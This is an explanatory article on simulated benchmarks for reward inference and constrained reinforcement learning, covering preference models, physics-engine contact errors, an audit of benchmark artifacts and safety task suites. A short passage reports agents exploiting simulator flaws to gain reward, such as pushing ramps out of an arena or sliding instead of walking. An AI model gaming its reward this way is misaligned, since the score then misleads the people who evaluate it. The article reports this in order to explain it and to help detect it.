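# Simulated benchmark environments for evaluating reward inference and constrained reinforcement learning

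## What does a simulated benchmark test when the reward or the constraint must be learned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. In the simplest case, a designer specifies the reward, but this is hard for many tasks because nobody has a formula for considerate driving or a properly cleaned table. Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate a reward from what people do or prefer, and related methods that estimate the limits a careful person observes. They test these methods mostly on simulated robots, where they can define the true reward or limits, hide them from the learner, and then use them to score the result.

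### Decision problems with and without a constraint

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (for a robot, the positions and velocities of its parts), a set of actions (the forces its motors can apply), a distribution of starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

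A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which charges for unsafe behaviour, and a threshold $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that the standard way to state a safety requirement should be as a limit on cost. The agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below $d$. They released the task suite Safety Gym with this proposal. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but they objected that no one can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it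 is too large.

The limit $d$ in this formula applies to the average cost. Suppose each step inside a forbidden zone costs 1 and, ignoring discounting, $d$ is 5. A policy that spends ten steps in the zone in half of its episodes and none in the rest has an expected cost of 5, so it satisfies the constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft constraint. The constraint is hard when $d$ equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, normally zero. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, requires the expected cost to stay under the threshold from every state, not just on average over starting positions.

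Discounting also affects whether a given threshold $d$ is strict or lax. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps has an undiscounted total of 1,000 but a discounted total of about 100. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many safety tasks set the threshold on the undiscounted total per episode, while the theory uses the discounted total.

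### What the learner has to find

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer supplies both the reward and the cost. The agent receives both values during training, so the only difficulty is finding a good policy that keeps the cost below the threshold.

In reward inference, the learner is not given the reward function and must estimate it from evidence of what somebody wants. The oldest form is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is an expert's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for it in 2000: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent to act well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the problem is underspecified. A reward of zero everywhere is "consistent" with any behaviour, because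 it makes every policy optimal.

In constraint inference, the learner knows the reward and has to infer the constraint. If a demonstrator takes a detour that the reward does not explain, the learner concludes that something on the direct route is off limits. Researchers usually take the reward as known because many combinations of reward and constraint would account for the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues explain in the survey. Even with a known reward, more than one constraint can fit, because a region the demonstrator avoided looks the same in the data as one it had no reason to visit. Many methods therefore search for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour.

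A constraint and a reward penalty can explain the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour when rewards change, so a method that learns one cannot always replace a method that learns the other. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a short route earns 10 and a longer one 9, yet the demonstrator always takes the longer one. The learner can explain this by forbidding a state on the short route or by attaching a penalty of 1.5 to that state. If the reward of the longer route then falls to 8, an agent that learned the penalty switches to the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent that learned the constraint still takes the longer one.

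### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner's evidence comes mainly from demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. Demonstrations are recorded trajectories of someone assumed to do well on the hidden reward and respect the hidden constraint. In a pairwise comparison, a teacher looks at two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. Comparisons help when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot perform it, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is very different from a human's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds.

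To get from answers to a reward, the learner needs a model of how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards of two clips, the teacher prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} .$$

If two clips have rewards of 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the teacher picks the better clip with probability 0.73. The learner infers rewards from the teacher's recorded choices by adjusting its reward estimate, normally a neural network, until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as closely as possible.

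The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Multiplying both totals by 4 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.98, so the scale of the reward reflects how consistent the teacher is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, makes this explicit with a "rationality constant" that multiplies the totals. At zero the teacher chooses at random, and as the constant grows its choices become closer to error-free. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

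### The recipe, followed through one example

Most experiments in this field first prepare the evidence to learn from, then follow the steps listed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022): learn a reward, train a policy on it, and evaluate the policy on the known true reward. In one example task, a point robot, which is a dot that accelerates across a flat floor, must reach a goal and stay out of a zone.

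1. The researchers write the ground truth into the simulator: a reward that rises as the robot nears the goal, and a cost for every step inside the zone.
2. They hide it. For constraint inference they hide only the zone; for reward inference they hide the goal too.
3. They generate evidence from the hidden quantities. An expert policy, trained with full knowledge of the zone, produces paths that bend around it. Alternatively a scripted teacher, a program with access to the true reward, answers the comparison questions.
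4. The learner infers a reward or a constraint from this evidence.
5. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm computes a policy for the inferred reward or constraint.
6. The researchers run that policy and mark it with the ground truth.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a preference version of this task in a maze with an undesirable region in the middle. After 25 well-chosen comparisons, the trained policy went around the region to reach the goal.

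Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, ran the constraint version on four floor plans. Their own method, CF-KKT, learned only from the expert's safe paths. Two comparison methods, ICSDICE and SMODICE, also received paths that could cross the zone. The researchers first scored how well the inferred zone matched the true one, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so that 1 is a perfect match. They then sent the robot to the goal from 20 starting points with the inferred zone as its map. The results for the floor plan named Disk follow (a return closer to zero is better).

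| Map used for planning | Overlap with true zone | Share of steps inside true zone | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMODICE | 0.363 | 0.181 | −46.4 |
| ICSDICE | 0.428 | 0.140 | −47.1 |
| CF-KKT | 0.815 | 0.080 | −48.3 |
| True zone | 1 | 0.000 | −48.5 |

The return ranks the maps in exactly the wrong order, because the robot cut through the forbidden zone more often with worse maps and the shortcut raised its return. Time spent in the zone is no better as a sole measure. On another plan, a method that imitates the expert without inferring any constraint spent only 0.1% of its steps in the zone but reached the goal from just 5 of the 20 starts.

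### Why researchers use simulators

The last step of the recipe is impossible with real demonstrators. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, whose exact constraints nobody can state, so there is nothing to compare an inferred constraint with. Lee and colleagues make the same point about a person's reward function. A simulator also makes it safe for an agent to learn by trial and error, which involves trying dangerous things. A simulated robot can drive into an obstacle thousands of times without hurting anyone.

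Evidence from scripted teachers is artificial because they answer from the same measure later used to score the policy, while people tire, make mistakes and care about other things. Some experiments compare both kinds of teacher on the same tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that on most of their simulated robots, human answers were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient. Human answers worked better on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favour an upright posture. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones. The gap was larger on one walking dataset, where the score was 108.1 with scripted teachers and 90.8 with human ones. On tasks this simple, scripted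 teachers are a fair substitute for people, though they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

### When a good mark is evidence

A high benchmark score supports an inferred reward or constraint only if a wrong inference would have scored lower. A benchmark can fail this condition without its designers noticing, because, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns, designers of simulated tasks "may inadvertently design environments that are actually impossible or too easy".

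Shin and colleagues tested whether the reward matters in existing datasets of recorded robot behaviour. Before training a policy, they replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average. On a small maze, the policy trained with the true reward scored 104.4, while the better of the two trivial rewards gave 56.5 and random actions gave 49.5, so the reward matters there. On a dataset for Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the true reward gave 1,152 and the constant reward 1,193. Researchers often report a learned reward's score as a fraction of the true reward's score, and by that measure an uninformative reward gets 104% on Hopper. Shin and colleagues kept only the tasks where going without the true reward lowered the score by more than 20% of the gap between the true-reward score and the worst uninformed score.

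Constraints need a corresponding check that pursuing the reward alone would lead the agent into the forbidden zone. If the zone lay away from every short route, an algorithm that inferred no constraint would still get a perfect score. Ray and colleagues therefore ran unconstrained algorithms on their tasks to show that an agent that pursues only the reward does not end up safe by accident.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the inferred reward may be wrong, or it may be right but training on it may have failed. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that these cases cannot be distinguished from the policy's behaviour alone. A run with the true reward or constraint in place of the inferred one helps separate them. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the planner that had the true zone still spent 6% of its steps inside it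 on one floor plan, because the robot's controller clipped corners. Some of the other methods' violations on that plan may therefore have nothing to do with inference.

### Engine, suite, dataset and library

Researchers often refer to a benchmark by a single name, although four separate components contribute to the score. A physics engine computes how bodies move and touch. MuJoCo is the most common one in this literature, and PhysX is another. A task suite adds the robots, goals and scoring rules, as the DeepMind Control Suite does for MuJoCo. A dataset holds recorded behaviour for methods that learn without acting, and the standard example is D4RL, the collection that Shin and colleagues checked. An algorithm library, such as Stable-Baselines3, supplies tested implementations of the learning algorithms.

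"HalfCheetah" can refer to a two-legged running robot simulated in MuJoCo, a task that rewards the robot for running forward, or any of several D4RL datasets that differ in how skilled the recorded policies were. The constraint-inference benchmark of 2022 adds a version with a forbidden stretch of track. When Shin and colleagues removed the true reward, the score on their measure fell by 20% with the dataset of random behaviour but did not fall with the dataset of expert behaviour. The engine, robot and learning algorithm were the same in both runs, so the dataset alone determined whether the score could be used to evaluate a learned reward.

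## Which physics engines do the benchmarks run on, and when do they decide the score?

Benchmarks compute rewards, costs and success checks from states that a physics engine produces, so an engine error can change a policy's score even when the policy has no flaw. Reliable methods exist for computing how a robot moves through empty space, but walking and grasping depend on contact, which is much harder to compute and which engines handle in different ways.

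### What an engine does in one time step

An engine moves the simulation forward in steps of a few milliseconds. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe the work within a step, which runs in this order:

1. The engine computes how the joints would move if the robot touched nothing. With joint positions $q$, velocities $v$, motor forces $\tau$ and step length $\Delta t$, it solves $M(q)\,v_{\text{free}} = M(q)\,v + (\tau - b(q,v))\,\Delta t$. Here $M$ describes how hard the joints are to accelerate, and $b$ collects gravity and the forces that rotation causes. For a can in free fall, a 4 ms step adds about 0.04 m/s of downward speed.
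2. Collision detection finds which shapes touch or overlap, how deeply, and in which direction they would have to move to separate. The usual algorithms need convex shapes, which have no hollows, so a basket enters the simulator as dozens of small convex pieces.
3. A contact solver finds the forces that keep bodies from passing through each other and that produce friction.
4. The engine multiplies the corrected velocities by the step length and adds the result to the positions.

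The contact solver has the hardest job. Let $\lambda_N$ be the force with which two touching surfaces push each other apart, $c_N$ the speed at which they separate, $\lambda_T$ the friction force and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. The standard rules for rigid bodies are

$$\lambda_N \ge 0,\qquad c_N \ge 0,\qquad \lambda_N\, c_N = 0,\qquad \lVert\lambda_T\rVert \le \mu\,\lambda_N .$$

A contact can push but not pull, and surfaces that are moving apart exert no force on each other. Friction has an upper limit and opposes the direction of sliding. Satisfying all these rules exactly is slow, and sometimes many solutions exist, so every engine simplifies something.

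### How MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet treat contact

MuJoCo replaces the exact problem with a convex one, which has a single best answer that a computer can find quickly. As a result, sliding objects can push on each other while they separate at $\mu$ times the sliding speed. Over one step this opens a gap of $\Delta t\,\mu$ times that speed, which is 1 mm for a 2 ms step, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and sliding at 1 m/s. MuJoCo also makes contacts slightly soft, and Le Lidec and colleagues object that the amount of softness is based on numerical convenience rather than any property of the material.

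PhysX and Bullet both treat bodies as rigid but correct overlaps differently. PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within the time step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set. Bullet's solver may stop after a fixed number of iterations, before it has fully solved the problem. According to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), a spring-and-damper correction then enforces the contact.

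Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared physics engines in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* by starting a simulated 10 g can partly inside the floor of a basket and recording how fast each engine pushed it out.

| Engine and setting | Peak speed from a 10 mm overlap | Peak speed from a 20 mm overlap |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, as one task suite sets it | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
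| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, stronger error correction | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

PhysX reacted the least strongly of the engines to a 10 mm overlap, but about four times as strongly as default MuJoCo to a 20 mm overlap. Changing one setting changed Bullet's result tenfold, so the engine's name is not enough to predict how a benchmark will handle an overlap.

### Which suites use which engine

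MuJoCo dominates locomotion and safety benchmarks, while manipulation suites divide between MuJoCo and PhysX.

| Engine | Task suites |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | DeepMind Control Suite; Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium; the manipulation suites LIBERO and RoboCasa |
| MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors | CRAX |
| PhysX, through NVIDIA's Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | RoboLab and RoboDojo, both for manipulation |
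| PhysX, through the simulator SAPIEN | ManiSkill and RoboTwin, both for manipulation |
| Bullet | Bullet-Safety-Gym |

Most of these suites first ran on ordinary processors. A graphics processor (GPU) can simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once, which helps because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of steps. Two GPU simulators appeared in 2021: Brax, which has its own engine, and Isaac Gym, which uses PhysX and preceded Isaac Lab. MuJoCo later gained GPU versions called MJX and MuJoCo Warp. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) lists PhysX, MJX and MuJoCo Warp as the GPU engines that robot-learning platforms commonly use. In 2025 NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research announced Newton, an open-source GPU engine that can use MuJoCo Warp as its physics solver.

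Training in *CRAX* runs up to 200 times faster than in comparable safety suites that run on CPUs, so researchers can run more repetitions and search more settings. But researchers have been slow to switch to newer simulators. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for robot hands and found 54 that train by reinforcement learning in GPU simulators, mostly in Isaac Gym. Among the papers from 2025, nine used Isaac Gym and three used its successors. In the incomplete count for 2026, two used Isaac Gym and four used its successors.

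Faster simulation can be less accurate. Le Lidec and colleagues describe the contact models in Isaac Gym and Brax as elementary, because their designers focused on running many simulations in parallel. The same engine can also give different results on a GPU and a CPU. Zhou and colleagues saved the state just before a test tube flew out of a rack in RoboDojo and continued from there in the GPU and CPU versions of PhysX. The GPU version computed an overlap of about 13 mm, and the tube flew out at 2.6 m/s. The CPU version found no overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. They saw the same pattern in a second event.

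### Where the engines disagree

Comparing engines is difficult because no exact solution exists for a robot with many contacts. Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, therefore compared each engine with itself. They simulated the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX with a step of 1/64 ms, which gave each engine its own reference path. They then lengthened the step and measured how far the bodies deviated from that path over short stretches. MuJoCo was the most consistent on all four models, often by orders of magnitude. It was also the fastest on the robot models but the slowest on a pile of 27 loose capsules.

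The most practical test had a robot hand hold a capsule while the arm swung around, to find the longest time step at which the hand still held on.

| Engine | Longest step that kept the grasp |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |

In every engine in the table, the grasp held the capsule when the time steps were short enough, so the same grasp could succeed or fail in the same engine depending only on step length. Benchmark users rarely examine this setting.

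These results favour MuJoCo, which Erez and colleagues acknowledge they developed, but two other limits matter more. First, the engines have changed since 2015, when PhysX still left out some of the forces that arise in rotating bodies. Second, a self-consistent engine can still be unrealistic, because it can settle very precisely on the wrong motion. *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022) cites a comparison in which PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, matched real manipulation data better than MuJoCo did.

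Le Lidec and colleagues isolated the effect of contact handling by rewriting several engines' contact solvers inside one program. In one experiment, a controller made a four-legged robot walk at a target speed. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground with a coefficient of 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, the speeds soon diverged, because the feet slid often and the models differ mainly in how they treat sliding. Many locomotion benchmarks require running forward on a flat, high-friction floor, which is thus among the tasks least sensitive to the contact model, at least for a controller that keeps correcting its own errors.

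Large differences in mass also cause simulation failures. Solvers that handle contacts one at a time, as PhysX and Bullet do by default, failed to find a valid solution when Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes in MuJoCo and PhysX. MuJoCo passed all 13, while PhysX failed only the scene in which a heavy cube lands on a light one, where the light cube shot away at 63 m/s.

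### An audit of benchmark failures

Isolated scenes do not show how often an engine error changes a benchmark result. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues released SimuGuard, a tool that traces individual failures back to the engine. They developed it mainly on RoboTwin 2.0, a suite for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a 4 ms step. In one episode, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one step, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

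SimuGuard first records the motor commands, object positions, velocities and contacts at every physics step. The recording does not change the simulation. In a test, all 59 tracked objects followed identical paths with the tool on and off.

A detector then searches the recording for contact artifacts in three stages. The first stage looks for an object that touched something within the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. The object must also travel at least 4 cm soon afterwards, either flying freely or hitting its container violently. The second stage discards ordinary falls. An object that drops a height $\Delta z$ reaches a speed of $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, and the detector keeps an event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast as this. For a 5 cm drop, the fall speed is about 1 m/s. The third stage discards events in which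 the robot moved the object indirectly, for example by pushing a basket with bread inside. Five engineers who watched clips of one task without knowing their origin judged 37 of 40 detected events physically implausible.

SimuGuard replays an episode to find out whether an artifact decided its outcome. The tool rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. The replay has to start there because PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once bodies are touching. Zhou and colleagues checked this method on 96 failures, and every replay matched its recording bit for bit.

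The researchers reran 21 failures of the can task, changing one parameter shortly before the artifact and keeping everything else the same. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 1 m/s turned 18 of the failures into successes. Making the can ten times heavier did the same for 14, and giving the solver more iterations did so for 12.

#### A false overlap in thin walls

Artifacts clustered in five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with the robot's actions, failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though the program that generates them has access to the exact position of every object.

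When the can flew out, PhysX typically computed an overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. Removing that distance within one step requires a speed of

$$\frac{0.0215\ \text{m}}{0.004\ \text{s}} \approx 5.4\ \text{m/s},$$

which is close to the typical change of 4.4 m/s in the can's velocity. But the overlap did not exist. In the episodes that the researchers traced, the two pieces in question were typically 15 mm apart.

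The error came from a constant in PhysX's collision detection. To find the closest points of two convex pieces, the engine builds small triangles and ignores any that are too thin. PhysX 5.3.1 ignores a triangle when the squared length of the cross product of two of its sides is at most $2^{-23}$, or about $1.19\times10^{-7}$, with lengths in metres. A right triangle whose two shorter sides are 1.8 cm gives $(0.018^2)^2 \approx 1.05\times10^{-7}$, so the engine discards it even though it isn't thin. The search then stops early at the wrong points, and the engine reports an overlap equal to the gap between the objects plus the thickness of a piece.

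PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the constant to $2^{-46}$, but SAPIEN still shipped the older version. Zhou and colleagues changed only this constant and recomputed 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. All the false contacts disappeared, and the real ones kept their depth.

They also tested how the engines respond to a genuine overlap by starting the can in 300 poses around the basket, nearly all of them overlapping it. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can out in 91% of poses, compared with 5% for MuJoCo with its default settings. This difference also depends on settings. With stiffer contacts, MuJoCo threw the can out in 42% of poses, and PhysX did so in none of them when the separation speed was limited to 0.1 m/s.

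#### The effect on scores

With the constant repaired, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the released version. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The gap of nine successes could partly be luck, but a second model, HyVLA, also improved, from 269 to 290 successes in 300 episodes. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's score barely changed, with 719 successes in 780 episodes after the repair and 721 before.

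An artifact does not always cause the failure in which it occurs. The researchers replayed LingBot-VA's flagged episodes with a brief speed limit on the ejected object alone. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes. Of the 19 successes that contained an artifact, 10 became failures, since a can that flies up sometimes lands back in the basket. These changes partly offset each other, so the overall success rate rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%.

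The physics engine also distorts RoboTwin's choice of test scenes before any policy runs, because RoboTwin scores policies only on scenes where the scripted demonstration succeeds. On the can task, it skipped 22 scenes because the demonstration failed, and 16 of those demonstrations contained an artifact.

Physical settings can change scores even without a bug. Raising the can's mass from 10 g to 100 g, still light for a can, increased LingBot-VA's success rate on that task from 74.4% to 95.6%, a gain that many papers would present as a major improvement in the policy.

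#### Other manipulation suites

Outside thin-walled containers, artifacts mostly have a small effect on scores. Zhou and colleagues audited four more suites and compared the reported success rates with the rates after removing episodes with an artifact. The other policies in the table, π0.5 and XR-1, are general-purpose robot-control models.

| Suite and engine | Change in points | Reported | Corrected | Policy | Episodes |
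|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (PhysX) | +8.5 | 40.0% | 48.5% | XR-1 | 40 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, all tasks (PhysX) | +2.2 | 90.8% | 93.0% | LingBot-VA | 2,060 |
| RoboCasa (MuJoCo) | +1.0 | 61.7% | 62.7% | XR-1 | 300 |
| RoboLab (PhysX) | +0.4 | 28.1% | 28.5% | π0.5 | 2,400 |
| LIBERO (MuJoCo) | +0.3 | 95.2% | 95.5% | π0.5 | 400 |

The large change on RoboDojo comes from only 40 episodes. The detector was much less reliable on RoboLab than on RoboTwin. Human review confirmed only about a quarter of its RoboLab flags, and the corrected rate accounts for this. Objects on RoboLab also stuck to the robot's open gripper or passed through it. An automatic rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes for this separate problem, and the researchers confirmed 10 of the 20 they checked.

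A conspicuous physics error can have little effect on the score, as in LIBERO. In 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states, objects are up to 38 mm inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 m/s, but they come to rest before the policy acts. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2% of episodes with these faulty starts and 94.8% of the others.

### Contact forces as costs

An engine error is more serious when the benchmark uses the faulty quantity itself as the ground truth. A cost computed from contact forces includes any error in those forces, whereas a success check based on an object's final position is often unaffected by a brief error.

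In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo computed a force of 412 N between a mug and a microwave, about the weight of a 42 kg object. It based this on an overlap of 243 mm, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. In RoboDojo, a 60 g test tube, which weighs 0.6 N, received an impulse of 1.08 newton-seconds at a single false contact point, an average force of 270 N over a 4 ms step. A safety benchmark that penalised hard impacts would have given the policy a large penalty in both cases.

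Simulated contact forces can be unreliable even when the motion is right. Several combinations of forces can hold a resting cube still, including some that pull its corners in opposite directions and cancel out. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that treat contacts one at a time produce these opposing forces, which a real force sensor might not register. A cost that adds up the size of every contact force would still count them. MuJoCo's soft contacts largely avoid this problem, but the forces it computes depend on how soft the contacts are.

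Costs that depend only on whether contact occurs, such as the one in CRAX for touching the ground with a restricted limb, limit the effect of engine errors because a false contact adds one unit, however large the computed force. These costs are still wrong if the engine detects contact between bodies that are apart. In constraint inference, such an error could make a careful demonstrator appear to break the constraint that the learner is supposed to recover.

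### Policies that exploit engine errors

LingBot-VA triggered RoboTwin's engine errors by accident, and they helped it in some episodes and hurt it in others. Reinforcement learning shifts this balance toward the errors that help, because training makes actions that increase the reward more frequent, even when the increase comes from an engine error.

Zhou and colleagues cite two reports from 2020 of agents exploiting simulator flaws. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, which ran on MuJoCo, agents learned to use flaws in the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena, where their opponents could not use them. In a collection of cases by DeepMind researchers, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Both examples involve older learning systems, but the behavior requires only a flaw that increases reward and enough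 trials to find it. GPU simulation allows far more trials, and the standard experiments in CRAX last 500 million steps.

The usual comparison with the ground-truth reward does not expose this behaviour, because a ground-truth reward for forward speed rewards both sliding and walking. A policy can therefore score well on both the inferred reward and the true one with motion that no real robot could perform. A better test is to run the finished policy with a shorter time step or in a second engine. If the return collapses under such a small change, it probably depended on the original engine's errors.

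### Do rankings survive imperfect physics?

Benchmark designers can argue that slightly inaccurate physics is acceptable as long as the benchmark ranks the methods correctly. For reward inference, they can add that the hidden reward exists only in the simulator, so a method can recover it correctly even if the physics is slightly wrong, as long as every method is tested in the same simulator. Realism becomes essential when researchers claim that the method that does better in simulation will also do better on a real robot.

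Researchers have tested that claim for manipulation policies. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) cite growing evidence that simulated and real performance agree in aggregate, across many tasks and environments. They note that success rates from simulation alone can be biased, and they correct the bias with a small number of paired trials, which run the same scene in simulation and on the real robot. Their estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs. If a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated scenes and scores 10 percentage points lower on the real robot in the paired trials, the estimate is 70%. The method needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials for equally precise results, but in another case they describe, the simulation differed too much from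 reality to help at all.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Zhou and colleagues ranked eight models by their simulated results on seven RoboDojo tasks and compared this ranking with one from published real-robot results. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings disagreed on X-VLA, which came fourth in simulation with 15.8% success but sixth on real robots with 3.3%. Removing the artifacts did not change the order of any two models, so the disagreements had other causes.

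On RoboTwin's five container tasks, the engine error changed the models' ranking. The researchers ran five models in both the released and repaired versions, then tested each model 30 times on a real two-armed robot.

| Model | Successes on the real robot (of 30) | In the released engine (of 100) | In the repaired engine (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
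| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

The correlation with the real-robot ranking rose from 0.40 in the released engine to 0.97 in the repaired one. Most of the change came from HyVLA, which ranked first in the released engine but fourth on the robot. The improvement is real, but the 0.97 is uncertain because neighbouring models in the real ranking differ by as little as one success in 30. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 additional episodes in the repaired engine. Including those would give it a success rate of 96.7%, move it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87.

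StarVLA came last in every column, far behind the others. The other four models were within eight points of each other in the released engine, where 12% of LingBot-VA's episodes contained an artifact, so engine errors were common enough to change their order. Errors of this size may reverse a five-point difference between two methods, but usually not a difference of 20 or 30 points. For much of reward inference, researchers cannot make this comparison, because robots such as HalfCheetah are simulator designs with no standard physical counterpart.

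## Which task suites test constrained reinforcement learning, and what do their scores mean?

The task suites for constrained reinforcement learning give the learner both the reward and the cost, so it doesn't have to infer either. But researchers who test constraint inference hide the same kind of costs from the learner, so a flawed way of scoring safety affects their results too. The usual score is the average return and average cost per episode, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost stays below a threshold, usually 25.

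### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 with 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. The Point robot turns and drives on a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The tasks are to reach a marked spot (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button) and move a box to a spot (Push). A robot earns reward for progress toward the target and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new target appears.

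The simulator records a cost of 1 for each step in which the robot does anything unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, touching a fragile vase, a pillar or a moving object, or pressing the wrong button. The robot observes its own motion and simulated lidar readings, which give the direction and distance of each type of object. The simulator rearranges the objects before every episode, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised route. Nine more environments have no hazards and let researchers check whether an algorithm can do the task without them.

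Ray and colleagues proposed three measures: the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. Safety Gym sets no cost limit. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps, and later benchmarks kept the limit of 25.

Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym followed in 2022. Its robots, which include a rolling ball and a drone, earn reward by running, circling, reaching goals or gathering objects. They incur cost by leaving a permitted area, moving too fast or touching something harmful. They observe their own motion and, when relevant, nearby objects. Safe-control-gym, another suite from that period, adds constraints to small control problems.

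*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on a current version of MuJoCo and added robots, camera images and new tasks. The most widely used addition is a set of speed-limit tasks, in which standard running robots such as HalfCheetah earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast. In another task, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, and a step incurs a cost of 1 if a forefinger joint, which can bend 20° to either side, bends more than 10°. The same release included SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

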